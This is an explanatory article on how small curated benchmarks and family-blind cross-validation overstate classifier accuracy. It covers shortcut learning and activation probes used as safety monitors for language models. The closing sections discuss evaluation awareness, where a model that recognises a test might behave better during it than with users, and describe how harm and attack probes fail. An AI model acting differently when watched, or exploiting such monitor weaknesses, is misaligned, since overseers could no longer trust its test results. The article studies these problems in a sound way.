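# Why classifiers trained on small curated benchmarks fail to generalise, and how leave-one-out evaluation can overstate their accuracy

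## What a classifier's accuracy figure claims

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, programs that identify a tumour's type from its gene activity, and the tools chatbot companies use to flag requests for help with a crime. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, labelling each with the right answer, and running a learning algorithm on them. They then publish a figure for how often the classifier is right. That figure often fails to hold for new cases, especially when the examples come from a small, hand-assembled collection.

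A feature is an attribute of a case that a classifier's rule can use, such as the words in a message. A label is the category that a person or procedure has assigned to the case. A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples, called items, for training or scoring classifiers. The learning algorithm adjusts the rule until it fits the labels of the training set. The developer then scores the rule on a test set, whose items played no part in training. Berrar (2024), in *Cross-validation*, defines a model as data plus algorithm, so the same algorithm trained on different items gives a different classifier.

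A classifier's accuracy on its training items is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. A program that merely stored every training prompt with its label would get all of them right but have no basis for judging any other prompt. Berrar gives the example of a curve with enough free coefficients to pass exactly through every data point. The curve fits the noise along with the trend, so its prediction for the next point may be far off. Younes (2025) explains the statistical reason in *Introduction to Machine Learning*. If a rule is fixed in advance, its average error over a random sample converges to its true error as the sample grows. This guarantee doesn't cover a trained rule's error on its own training sample, because the rule depends on every item in the sample and the individual errors are no longer independent. The training error is usually too low, sometimes by a wide margin. The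 guarantee does cover the error on a separate test set, provided that its items are a random sample of the cases that matter.

In symbols, the accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_P(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[f(X) = Y],$$

where $X$ is a case, $Y$ its true label and $P$ the population of future cases. The published figure is the share of correct answers on a finite test set, and it estimates this probability only if the test items resemble draws from $P$. Reports of accuracy usually leave $P$ unstated.

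### Counts and rates

Accuracy is one of several measures of a classifier's performance, and a poor one for rare events. The counts below come from a constructed example in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), in which the same classifier is run at the same setting on two test sets. An item is positive if it has the property the classifier is meant to detect, and negative otherwise.

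| | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 100 positives, 1,900 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 68 | 68 |
| Positives missed | 32 | 32 |
| Negatives flagged | 4 | 76 |
| Negatives passed | 96 | 1,824 |
| Detection rate | 68% | 68% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 94.6% |
| Share of flags that are right | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| AUC | 0.934 | 0.934 |

The detection rate is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all items that it gets right. The classifier is the same in the second column, but its accuracy rises from 82% to 94.6% because most items there are negative. More than half of its flags on that set are wrong, and a classifier that flagged nothing would score 95%.

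Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The first column has 10,000 possible pairs of a positive and a negative, so an AUC of 0.934 means the classifier ranks about 9,340 of them correctly.

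A detector with a good AUC can still be unusable, because a system that reads millions of messages can tolerate very few false alarms. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that frequency, a detector that caught every such message and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of positives caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of negatives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, went further by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold of a detector for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind.

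### Why safety benchmarks are small and hand-built

The textbook assumption is that the labelled data are a random sample from the population of interest. For many safety problems, collecting such a sample is impractical because positives are so rare. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about a million messages to find a hundred positives. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists higher frequencies for other categories in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, ranging from 5 in 10,000 for self-harm to about 6 in 100 for sexual content. Even at the highest of these rates, a random sample of 200 would contain only about a dozen positives.

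Labels are expensive too, and experts disagree about them. Clinicians who judged chatbot responses for OpenAI reached the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases. For some properties, it is unclear what evidence would determine the correct label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a language model whose training makes it give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may be giving a conditioned response, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell which. They argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence.

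So researchers write their own examples. In a well-known case, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and then made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as few words as possible. Three of them classified the answers of five chatbot set-ups by hand, with two judgements for each of 2,250 responses. This manual work explains why the suite has only 450 prompts. It is still used. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a safety filter in commercial use, includes XSTest among the six public benchmarks that track the filter's general competence.

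Even a carefully hand-built benchmark is a sample of its author's ideas, because the author decides what the items look like. Röttger and colleagues took care to vary vocabulary and sentence structure within each type, because earlier work had linked similarity between test cases to unstable results. OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to produce a bad response, and warns that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and classed 170 of them as testing only risks defined in advance, for instance with sentence templates for demographic bias or fixed lists of adversarial prompts.

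The habit extends beyond safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking whatever items were easy to get, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### An invented benchmark of 200 prompts

In this invented example, a small team assembles 200 labelled prompts to build a detector of harmful requests. The team writes 20 templates, such as "How do I get into a locked ___ without the owner noticing?", and fills each in eight ways, which gives 160 prompts. All eight variants of a template carry the same label. Team members write the other 40 prompts individually. Half of the templates and half of the individual prompts are harmful, so guessing would be right half the time.

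The eight variants of one template form a family, a group of items with a common origin. The origin can also be an author, a patient, a recording or a source dataset. Items in the same family are siblings. XSTest also contains siblings, but there a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart have opposite labels. In the invented benchmark siblings always have the same label, so a detector trained on one sibling can label another correctly just by recognising the template they share.

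The 200 prompts have only 60 separate origins: 20 templates and 40 one-offs. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for how much independent evidence such data hold,

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

with $N$ items in families of size $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between siblings. If $\rho$ were 0.6, the 160 template prompts would be worth about 31 independent ones, and the whole benchmark about 71. The correlation is rarely known, so for any claim about new families the safer number to quote is the count of families.

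### Three populations of future cases

A figure of 95% accuracy on this benchmark could be a claim about any of three kinds of input. The first is new items from known families, such as a ninth filling of the template about locked things. The second is new families of the same kind, such as a twenty-first template by the same team on a subject the first twenty don't cover. The third is deployment traffic, the messages that real users will send, with typing errors, other languages and a very different proportion of harmful requests.

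Each of these can be the right target, depending on how the classifier will be used. Baygin and colleagues discuss brain recordings, where a device that adapts to one patient only has to read new recordings from that patient, so its score should describe accuracy on known families. A diagnostic test, however, has to work on new people. They advise deciding first what will be new when the classifier is in use, then designing the test to match. For a detector of harmful requests, the right target is nearly always deployment traffic.

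*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction for tests of language models. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction helps, but "similar" still has to be defined. A ninth filling and a twenty-first template are both similar to the invented benchmark, yet a detector may do very well on one and badly on the other.

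A classifier's error rate can differ enormously between populations. Kramár and colleagues tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model. One simple probe, trained on short prompts, missed 13.7% of short attack prompts but, with the same threshold, 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts full of computer code. This probe averages its score over all the words of a prompt, so a brief harmful request hardly changes the average when the rest is harmless. Its false alarm rate also varied, from 1.05% on ordinary benign prompts to 11.4% on benign security questions chosen because they resemble attacks. A better design, also trained on short prompts, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, so the failure was fixable, but testing only on short prompts would not have revealed it.

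The obvious solution is to measure accuracy on deployment traffic, and some teams do. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* built test sets for six new kinds of threat from production traffic, adding a few benign cases where the traffic had too few. Other teams have no labelled traffic. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of how to predict whether a safety filter's verdict is correct, uses 13 public datasets instead.

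### Cross-validation

A benchmark of 200 items is barely large enough to set aside a test set. Baygin and colleagues consider a dataset of 120 items, 20 of them positive. Setting aside 15% for testing leaves about three positives in the test set, so one extra miss changes the detection rate by 33 percentage points. Cross-validation avoids this problem by using every item for both training and testing, in different rounds.

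In k-fold cross-validation the developer shuffles the items and cuts them into $k$ parts, or folds. With $k = 10$ and the invented benchmark, each fold holds 20 prompts. The developer trains a classifier on the other 180, scores it on the 20, and repeats this until each fold has had its turn. Every prompt has then received one prediction from a classifier that did not train on it, and the accuracy estimate is

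$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[f_{-k(i)}(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $f_{-k(i)}$ is the classifier trained without the fold that contains item $i$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often stratify the folds, which means keeping the proportion of positives roughly equal in each. Taken to its limit, with as many folds as items, the procedure becomes leave-one-out.

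As Younes points out, the accuracy figure strictly describes the training procedure, not the classifier the team will release. It is an average over ten classifiers, each trained on 180 prompts, while the released one trains on all 200. More data usually helps, so the estimate is slightly too low if the items are independent.

In the invented benchmark, shuffling ignores families, so when a template prompt is scored, on average more than six of its seven siblings are in the training set. Four fifths of the score comes from such prompts, so it mostly measures accuracy on known families, whatever the team intended. Repeating the training and scoring with new shuffles gives a steadier figure for the same population, which can make the figure look more trustworthy than it is.

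Suppose the team reports 95% accuracy, but the detector later scores 70% on new traffic of the kind it was meant for. The 25-point difference is the inflation in the reported score. Two questions need separate answers: whether the detector learned to recognise harmfulness or some simpler pattern in the templates' wording, and for which population 95% is a fair estimate. A detector that had learned only the wording could still receive an accurate, low score if the team tested it on new templates. One that had learned a good deal about harm could still have an inflated score, because training examples from the same templates had helped it with the hard cases.

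## How a small curated benchmark teaches shortcuts

An artefact is a regularity that comes from how people built a benchmark and may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artefact. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone. The hospital was a confounder, a property that varied with the label in the training data but wasn't what the classifier was meant to detect.

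Artefacts are in the data, while shortcuts are in the trained classifier. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute value $A = a$ as an artefact for a label $y$ when

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq \Pr(Y = y)$$

in the training data. If half of all prompts are harmful but 80% of those with the word "owner" are, the word meets this condition. Genuine signs of harm meet it too, so an artefact must also be a regularity that can fail outside the benchmark. A classifier may rely on only some of the artefacts in its training data.

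### Shortcuts and other kinds of error

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

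Learning a shortcut differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training items but fails on new items even from the same sources, like the program that stores every prompt with its label. A test set from those sources exposes overfitting. The star-and-moon network passes such a test because the test pictures have the same link between position and label, and its shortcut shows up only in a test that breaks that link.

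Shortcuts can arise even without label error, where some items have the wrong label, or test-set contamination, where test items or copies of them are also in the training set. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that artefacts don't make any item wrong. The fault lies in the mix of items. Deleting the copies ends the contamination, but the remaining test items still contain the artefacts.

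### How researchers noticed the problem

Computer vision researchers raised the alarm more than a decade ago. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 images from each of 12 photo collections and trained a classifier to name the collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, although most of the collections' creators had tried to sample the visual world as broadly as possible. (Classifiers can also name the source dataset of a text prompt, which matters for the later section on holding out whole families.)

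Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find photos containing a car. They measured average precision, which summarises what share of the photos a classifier flags are correct as its threshold for flagging falls. It averaged 53.4% when training and test photos came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. But for two of the collections, classifiers trained to find people scored higher on the other collections than on their own, mainly because two of the others were very easy. A change in score therefore also depends on how hard the new test set is.

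In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues found artefacts in a standard test of language understanding. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone, which should have done no better than guessing because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. It got 67% right on the SNLI benchmark and about 53% on its successor, MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a separate team found that hypothesis-only classifiers did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten such datasets.

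In a partial-input test, researchers train a classifier on a part of the input that should not be sufficient for the task and check whether it beats guessing. A low partial score doesn't prove that classifiers given the full input have learned the task. On the two harder rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark built to be difficult for existing models, a model given only the hypothesis scored about 42%, but one given both sentences scored only 43%.

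In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped cases like these under the name "shortcut learning". They recommended that researchers routinely test on data that differ systematically from the training data.

### The argument and the objections to it

The case against small curated benchmarks rests on four premises:

1. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label.
2. In a benchmark with few families, marks of the family predict the label, and they do so perfectly when each family has only one label.
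3. Such marks are often easier to learn than the intended property.
4. A test set from the same families doesn't penalise a classifier for using them.

If all four hold, a classifier will tend to learn the marks of the families, and its score will not reveal this.

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the training items, and it doesn't distinguish harmfulness from a turn of phrase that happens to occur in the harmful prompts. But classifiers don't use every available artefact. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an experiment that added a distinctive background sound to the training clips for each class. Most classes showed signs of a shortcut, but dog recordings with a clock in the background did not. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports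 that when the premise was missing at test time, three language models for the two-sentence task were only as accurate as always choosing the most common label, so they weren't predicting the answer from the hypothesis alone.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may use a clue in normal inputs and still fail when half the input is missing. The audio result counts against the claim that artefacts always produce shortcuts, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that training does not penalise shortcuts. Finding out whether a particular classifier has learned a particular shortcut therefore requires a separate test.

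In the invented benchmark of 200 prompts, prompts from the same template share a label, so the chance that a prompt is harmful given its template, $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid F = f)$, is always 0 or 1. Marks of origin are sometimes real evidence, since cows usually do stand on grass and a publisher's record does bear on whether its next story is true. Relying on such a mark is harmless if the link also holds in deployment, but the benchmark gives no way to check whether it does. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, makes this point about a fake-news corpus in which no publisher has both true and false articles. A rule about truth and a rule about publishers fit such data equally well, so no training objective computed on the data can distinguish them.

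Including both labels in each family, as XSTest does, breaks the link between family and label. Deleting the items that create such a link afterwards is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no", which is a strong sign that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, creating a new artefact.

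The evidence that artefacts are easier to learn is more mixed. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of image models, cites earlier findings that neural networks rely on simple features even when more complex, more informative ones are present. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once a simple predictor works. However, the preference for simple features depends on the classifier. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes artificial datasets with two useful features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract. Linear models were relatively unbiased between them, while networks with just one hidden layer relied too much on the easier feature. The order of learning also varies. In an image experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network learned one shortcut faster than the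 true label and another more slowly.

The result for linear models is relevant because many probes are linear, but it only concerns a choice between a more predictive feature and an easier one. When all the examples in a family have the same label, the family's distinguishing marks predict that label as well as the intended property does, so even a classifier with no bias towards easy features can still learn to rely on them. A linear probe also uses features that a large network has already computed, and some of those may make an artefact very easy to find. The next section describes probes that relied on the format of a prompt.

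A classifier that relies on an artefact loses some test accuracy when the artefact predicts the label imperfectly. A hypothesis-only classifier gets a third of SNLI wrong, so a classifier that scores 86% there must be using the premise too. But overall accuracy can hide how much it relies on the artefact. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second and 86.5% overall. Some of the gap between the groups may exist because the second is harder in other ways. The problem is worse with single-label families, because there are no test items on which the family's marks give the wrong answer.

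### What small size adds

Having few families makes accidental artefacts much more common. Take the 20 templates in the invented benchmark, half of them harmful, and imagine a thousand features of wording that have nothing to do with harm. Each template has or lacks each feature as if by the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature lines up with the label in at least 15 of the 20 templates, in either direction, is

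$$2\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.041.$$

So about 41 of the thousand useless features would label at least three quarters of the template prompts correctly. If each of the 160 prompts had a separate origin, the chance that even one of the thousand features would do this well would be below one in a million. Writing more variants of each template would make the benchmark larger but would not remove these accidental clues.

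More data from the same kind of source can strengthen an artefact. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, studied detectors of synthetic speech. Their main training set contains fake speech from only six synthesis systems, and its real and fake recordings differ in the stretches without speech. When they added a second training set with the same difference, real and fake recordings became easier to separate by these stretches alone.

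### What curation adds

Authors also have habits. The SNLI benchmark is large, and many crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, but they all read the same instructions. The example in those instructions had two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", the undecided one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one had pets sitting on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues found the same patterns across the dataset, where generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were signs of a true hypothesis and added purposes were signs of an undecided one. Workers often made a hypothesis false by adding a negation. Undecided hypotheses tended to be long and true ones short. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the workers. A benchmark written by one author has no other writers to dilute that author's habits.

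Curators often collect positives and negatives from different places, which gives a classifier another way to separate them. Torralba and Efros tested whether the "not a car" images in six collections were representative. They kept each collection's cars but drew the negatives from all six. For three of the collections, this cut the car detector's average precision by 16% to 20%, which suggests that the detectors had learned to tell cars from the backgrounds in one collection. They also observed that collections gathered automatically fared better than those gathered by hand, although the collections differed in other ways.

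### An audit of a fake-news corpus

Verma's audit, from September 2026, covers a popular corpus that has 44,898 news articles but few sources. All 21,417 genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely achieve an F1 score above 0.98 on this corpus. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. Verma trained the same simple linear classifier on different parts of the data.

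| What the classifier had to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and body, without cleaning | 0.994 |
| Title and body, cleaned | 0.981 |
| Cleaned, title only | 0.927 |
| Cleaned, without the 1,000 most telling words | 0.926 |
| Cleaned, with only 543 training articles | 0.933 |

For comparison, calling every article in the cleaned corpus fake would score about 0.63. The subject field alone is enough to tell genuine articles from fake ones, because the two groups share no subject labels. Cleaning removed the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. It also removed duplicates, without which step 19% of test articles would also have appeared word for word in the training set. These fixes lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so contamination and obvious clues account for little of the score.

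The remaining clue was house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays counted as evidence that a text was genuine, while "video" and "featured image" counted as evidence that it was fake. Deleting a thousand words had so little effect on accuracy because this style runs through the whole text.

Verma then tested the classifiers on new subjects. The best linear classifier's score fell from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12%. With the original proportions restored, it scored 0.943. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear classifier on a random test set (0.999) but much worse on new subjects. It scored 0.259 there because it flagged nearly everything as fake, and 0.689 with the original proportions restored. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects, so the usual check before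 release would not have revealed the problem.

Even this test was lenient, because the genuine articles on new subjects still came from Reuters. Splitting the corpus by date hardly lowered the scores, presumably because the publishers' styles were stable. To test the classifiers on different sources, Verma used LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Three classifiers trained on the news corpus had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, and all were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the drop. Still, nothing in the audit suggests that the classifiers had learned to judge truth.

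### Leaves from four countries

Gamage and Talagala (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification*, found a similar gap with photographs of leaves. They trained three kinds of classifier to sort leaves into five shapes, using datasets from Sri Lanka, China, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Accuracy was 71% to 98% when the training and test leaves came from the same dataset, and 23% to 50% when they came from different ones. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In every cross-dataset test, the classifiers recognised at most 13% of heart-shaped leaves.

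Classifiers may score highly within a dataset partly because they recognise species. The Sri Lankan set has 1,099 images but only 31 species, and it assigns each species a single shape. Gamage and Talagala split the images at random, so the training set usually contained other leaves of the same species as a test leaf. A classifier could therefore get the shape right by recognising the species. The coordinates of the leaf's centre were also among the most useful features for predicting shape. This is suspicious because a leaf's shape doesn't depend on where someone lays it on the paper, though the coordinates may carry some real information about its outline.

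However, the study can't show how much of the drop came from shortcuts, because the datasets also differ in their plants and in how people took the pictures, and the British images are plain silhouettes. Rubio and colleagues separate two causes of such a drop. The first is domain shift, a change in conditions, such as a new recording channel, that would hurt almost any classifier, including one that had learned the right features. The second is the failure of a shortcut, which happens when an artefact is no longer linked to the label.

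A cleaner test changes the artefact without changing the right answer. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) ran such a test in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, using a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the candidate solutions. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scale of the solutions' scores without changing their ranking, so the algorithms behaved exactly as before. The model's $R^2$, a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both versions. Part of the full model's advantage on the original version therefore came from information that had no bearing on the answer.

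### A possible counterexample

A study of scheduling software appears to show classifiers that transfer between two benchmarks with little loss. In *SEER*, Van Cauwelaert, Lombardi and Schaus (2026) describe work, first presented in 2014, that aimed to save computing time. Their software has a slow check that can rule out start times for tasks but often rules out none. They trained classifiers to predict whether running the check would be worthwhile, using snapshots from two collections of scheduling problems, BL and Pack.

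The classifiers did well within each collection. The best type, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had detection rates of about 89% to 95% on BL and 95% to 98% on Pack. Van Cauwelaert and colleagues called the results "not satisfactory" when they trained on one collection and tested on the other, which fits the pattern of poor generalisation, but they gave no figures. The small loss appeared only when they trained on the two collections merged. The forest's detection rates then stayed about the same, with slightly more false alarms on BL.

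Label error can't explain the failed transfer, because the software can run the check and record whether it ruled anything out. The share of positives can't explain it either, because it was 21% in both collections. Van Cauwelaert and colleagues suggest that a single collection may not have been representative enough, or that many of their 137 features had no real meaning. Merging the collections partly addressed both problems, because the classifier saw both kinds of scheduling problem in training and a pattern peculiar to one collection was less useful for the combined data.

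The merged classifier was still tested on known families. The Pack data hold 13,979 snapshots from only 20 scheduling problems, and the test snapshots probably came from the same problems as the training ones. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025) warns that, in the wider field of choosing algorithms automatically, useless models can appear to perform well when the training and test sets contain similar problems. Testing whether the merged classifier had learned a general rule would have required a third collection.

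## Three kinds of probe that learned the wrong property

A probe's features come from inside a language model. When the model reads a prompt, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token, often the last one in the prompt, and records the activations there for every item in a labelled set. The language model stays as it is, and only the probe trains, usually by logistic regression:

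$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x) + b)}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the average activation of the negative items from that of the positive items and use the difference as $w$. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) made 480 probes this way, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets, and kept the best layer for each set.

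Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Developers also hope that activations capture the meaning of a text, so that a probe can succeed where a filter based on vocabulary fails. However, what a probe responds to can depend on which token it reads. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the request, and a harm monitor raised a false alarm only when it read the activations at the user's instruction, apparently because of the alarming word. Gemma-3-12B refused, and the same monitor raised an alarm only at a later token, in the fixed text that follows a user's message, where it was tracking the model's own refusal.

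The labelled items often come from a contrast set, a group of texts meant to differ in one property. Some of these sets are tiny; *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares probes built from 16 pairs of prompts, from four of those pairs and from a single pair. Writers can't change a property without changing words, and the labels don't show which change was intended. One of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "(A) Yes" as the positive item and "(B) No" as the negative one. They balanced the letters across each training set so that they couldn't predict the label. But the positive item in this pair also expresses agreement, and a probe trained on a set full of such pairs would detect agreement as much as evaluation.

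Logistic regression could probably memorise even randomly shuffled labels for the 200 prompts in the invented benchmark, because each prompt is represented by several thousand numbers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an older safeguard, the control task, which gives words random labels to test whether a probe can learn those too. This detects memorisation but not confounders.

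### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than with users. Nguyen and colleagues looked for this ability in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred probe had an AUC of 0.816 on a set of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for a classifier using prompt length and 0.598 for one counting special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features.

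Those comparisons rule out only two simple shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe labelled as tests often had more structured or formatted elements, and that the probe could also label users' maths questions as tests if they resembled benchmark problems.

To test whether format explained such results, Devbunova (2026) paired each format with each context in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three collections of exam-style problems, and the user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote suitable user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For the remaining combination, evaluation in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

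The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which is the usual contrast in earlier work. The paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
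| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova set aside no test split for the standard probe, so its results on benchmark questions and ordinary requests are weak evidence of how it would perform on new prompts. The probe was not trained on the other two groups, and its classifications of those prompts followed their format almost every time.

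Length can't explain this, because Devbunova selected user requests that matched the benchmark questions in length, with 1,076 prompts in each group. Before matching, the median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for requests. Tone can't explain it either, since almost none of the requests were labelled as evaluation after being rewritten in formal, academic language with the same structure. The language model sometimes filled in answers while rewriting, which introduced an artefact. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

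The labels are open to dispute. A request rewritten as a question with four options is a deployment prompt only by origin, and a careful human reader might also call it a test. Conversely, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue is labelled a test, but without the rest of the dialogue and the question about it, little in the text may indicate one, so the standard probe's 0% isn't obviously a mistake. The experiment still shows that the usual training contrast can't separate context from format, and that a probe trained on it followed the format when the two conflicted.

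The paired probe is more promising, since training with format decorrelated from context cut false positives on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. However, Devbunova scored it on a random fifth of the same pooled data. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts from elsewhere, so origin still predicted the label perfectly. The probe may have learned to recognise the subject matter of ShareGPT or MuTual. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test how models handle harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them as evaluation, so the paired probe hadn't learned a general concept of being tested.

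Devbunova used only one language model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused the four groups of prompts and asked other models directly whether they were looking at an evaluation. The best AUC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508 on these prompts, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Probes built from separate contrast pairs did somewhat better on ten Gemma models, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layer, though averages across layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. Some information about context may therefore remain after controlling for format, but it is weak. Larger models may be different. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) claims that models shift from relying on format to relying on context as they grow.

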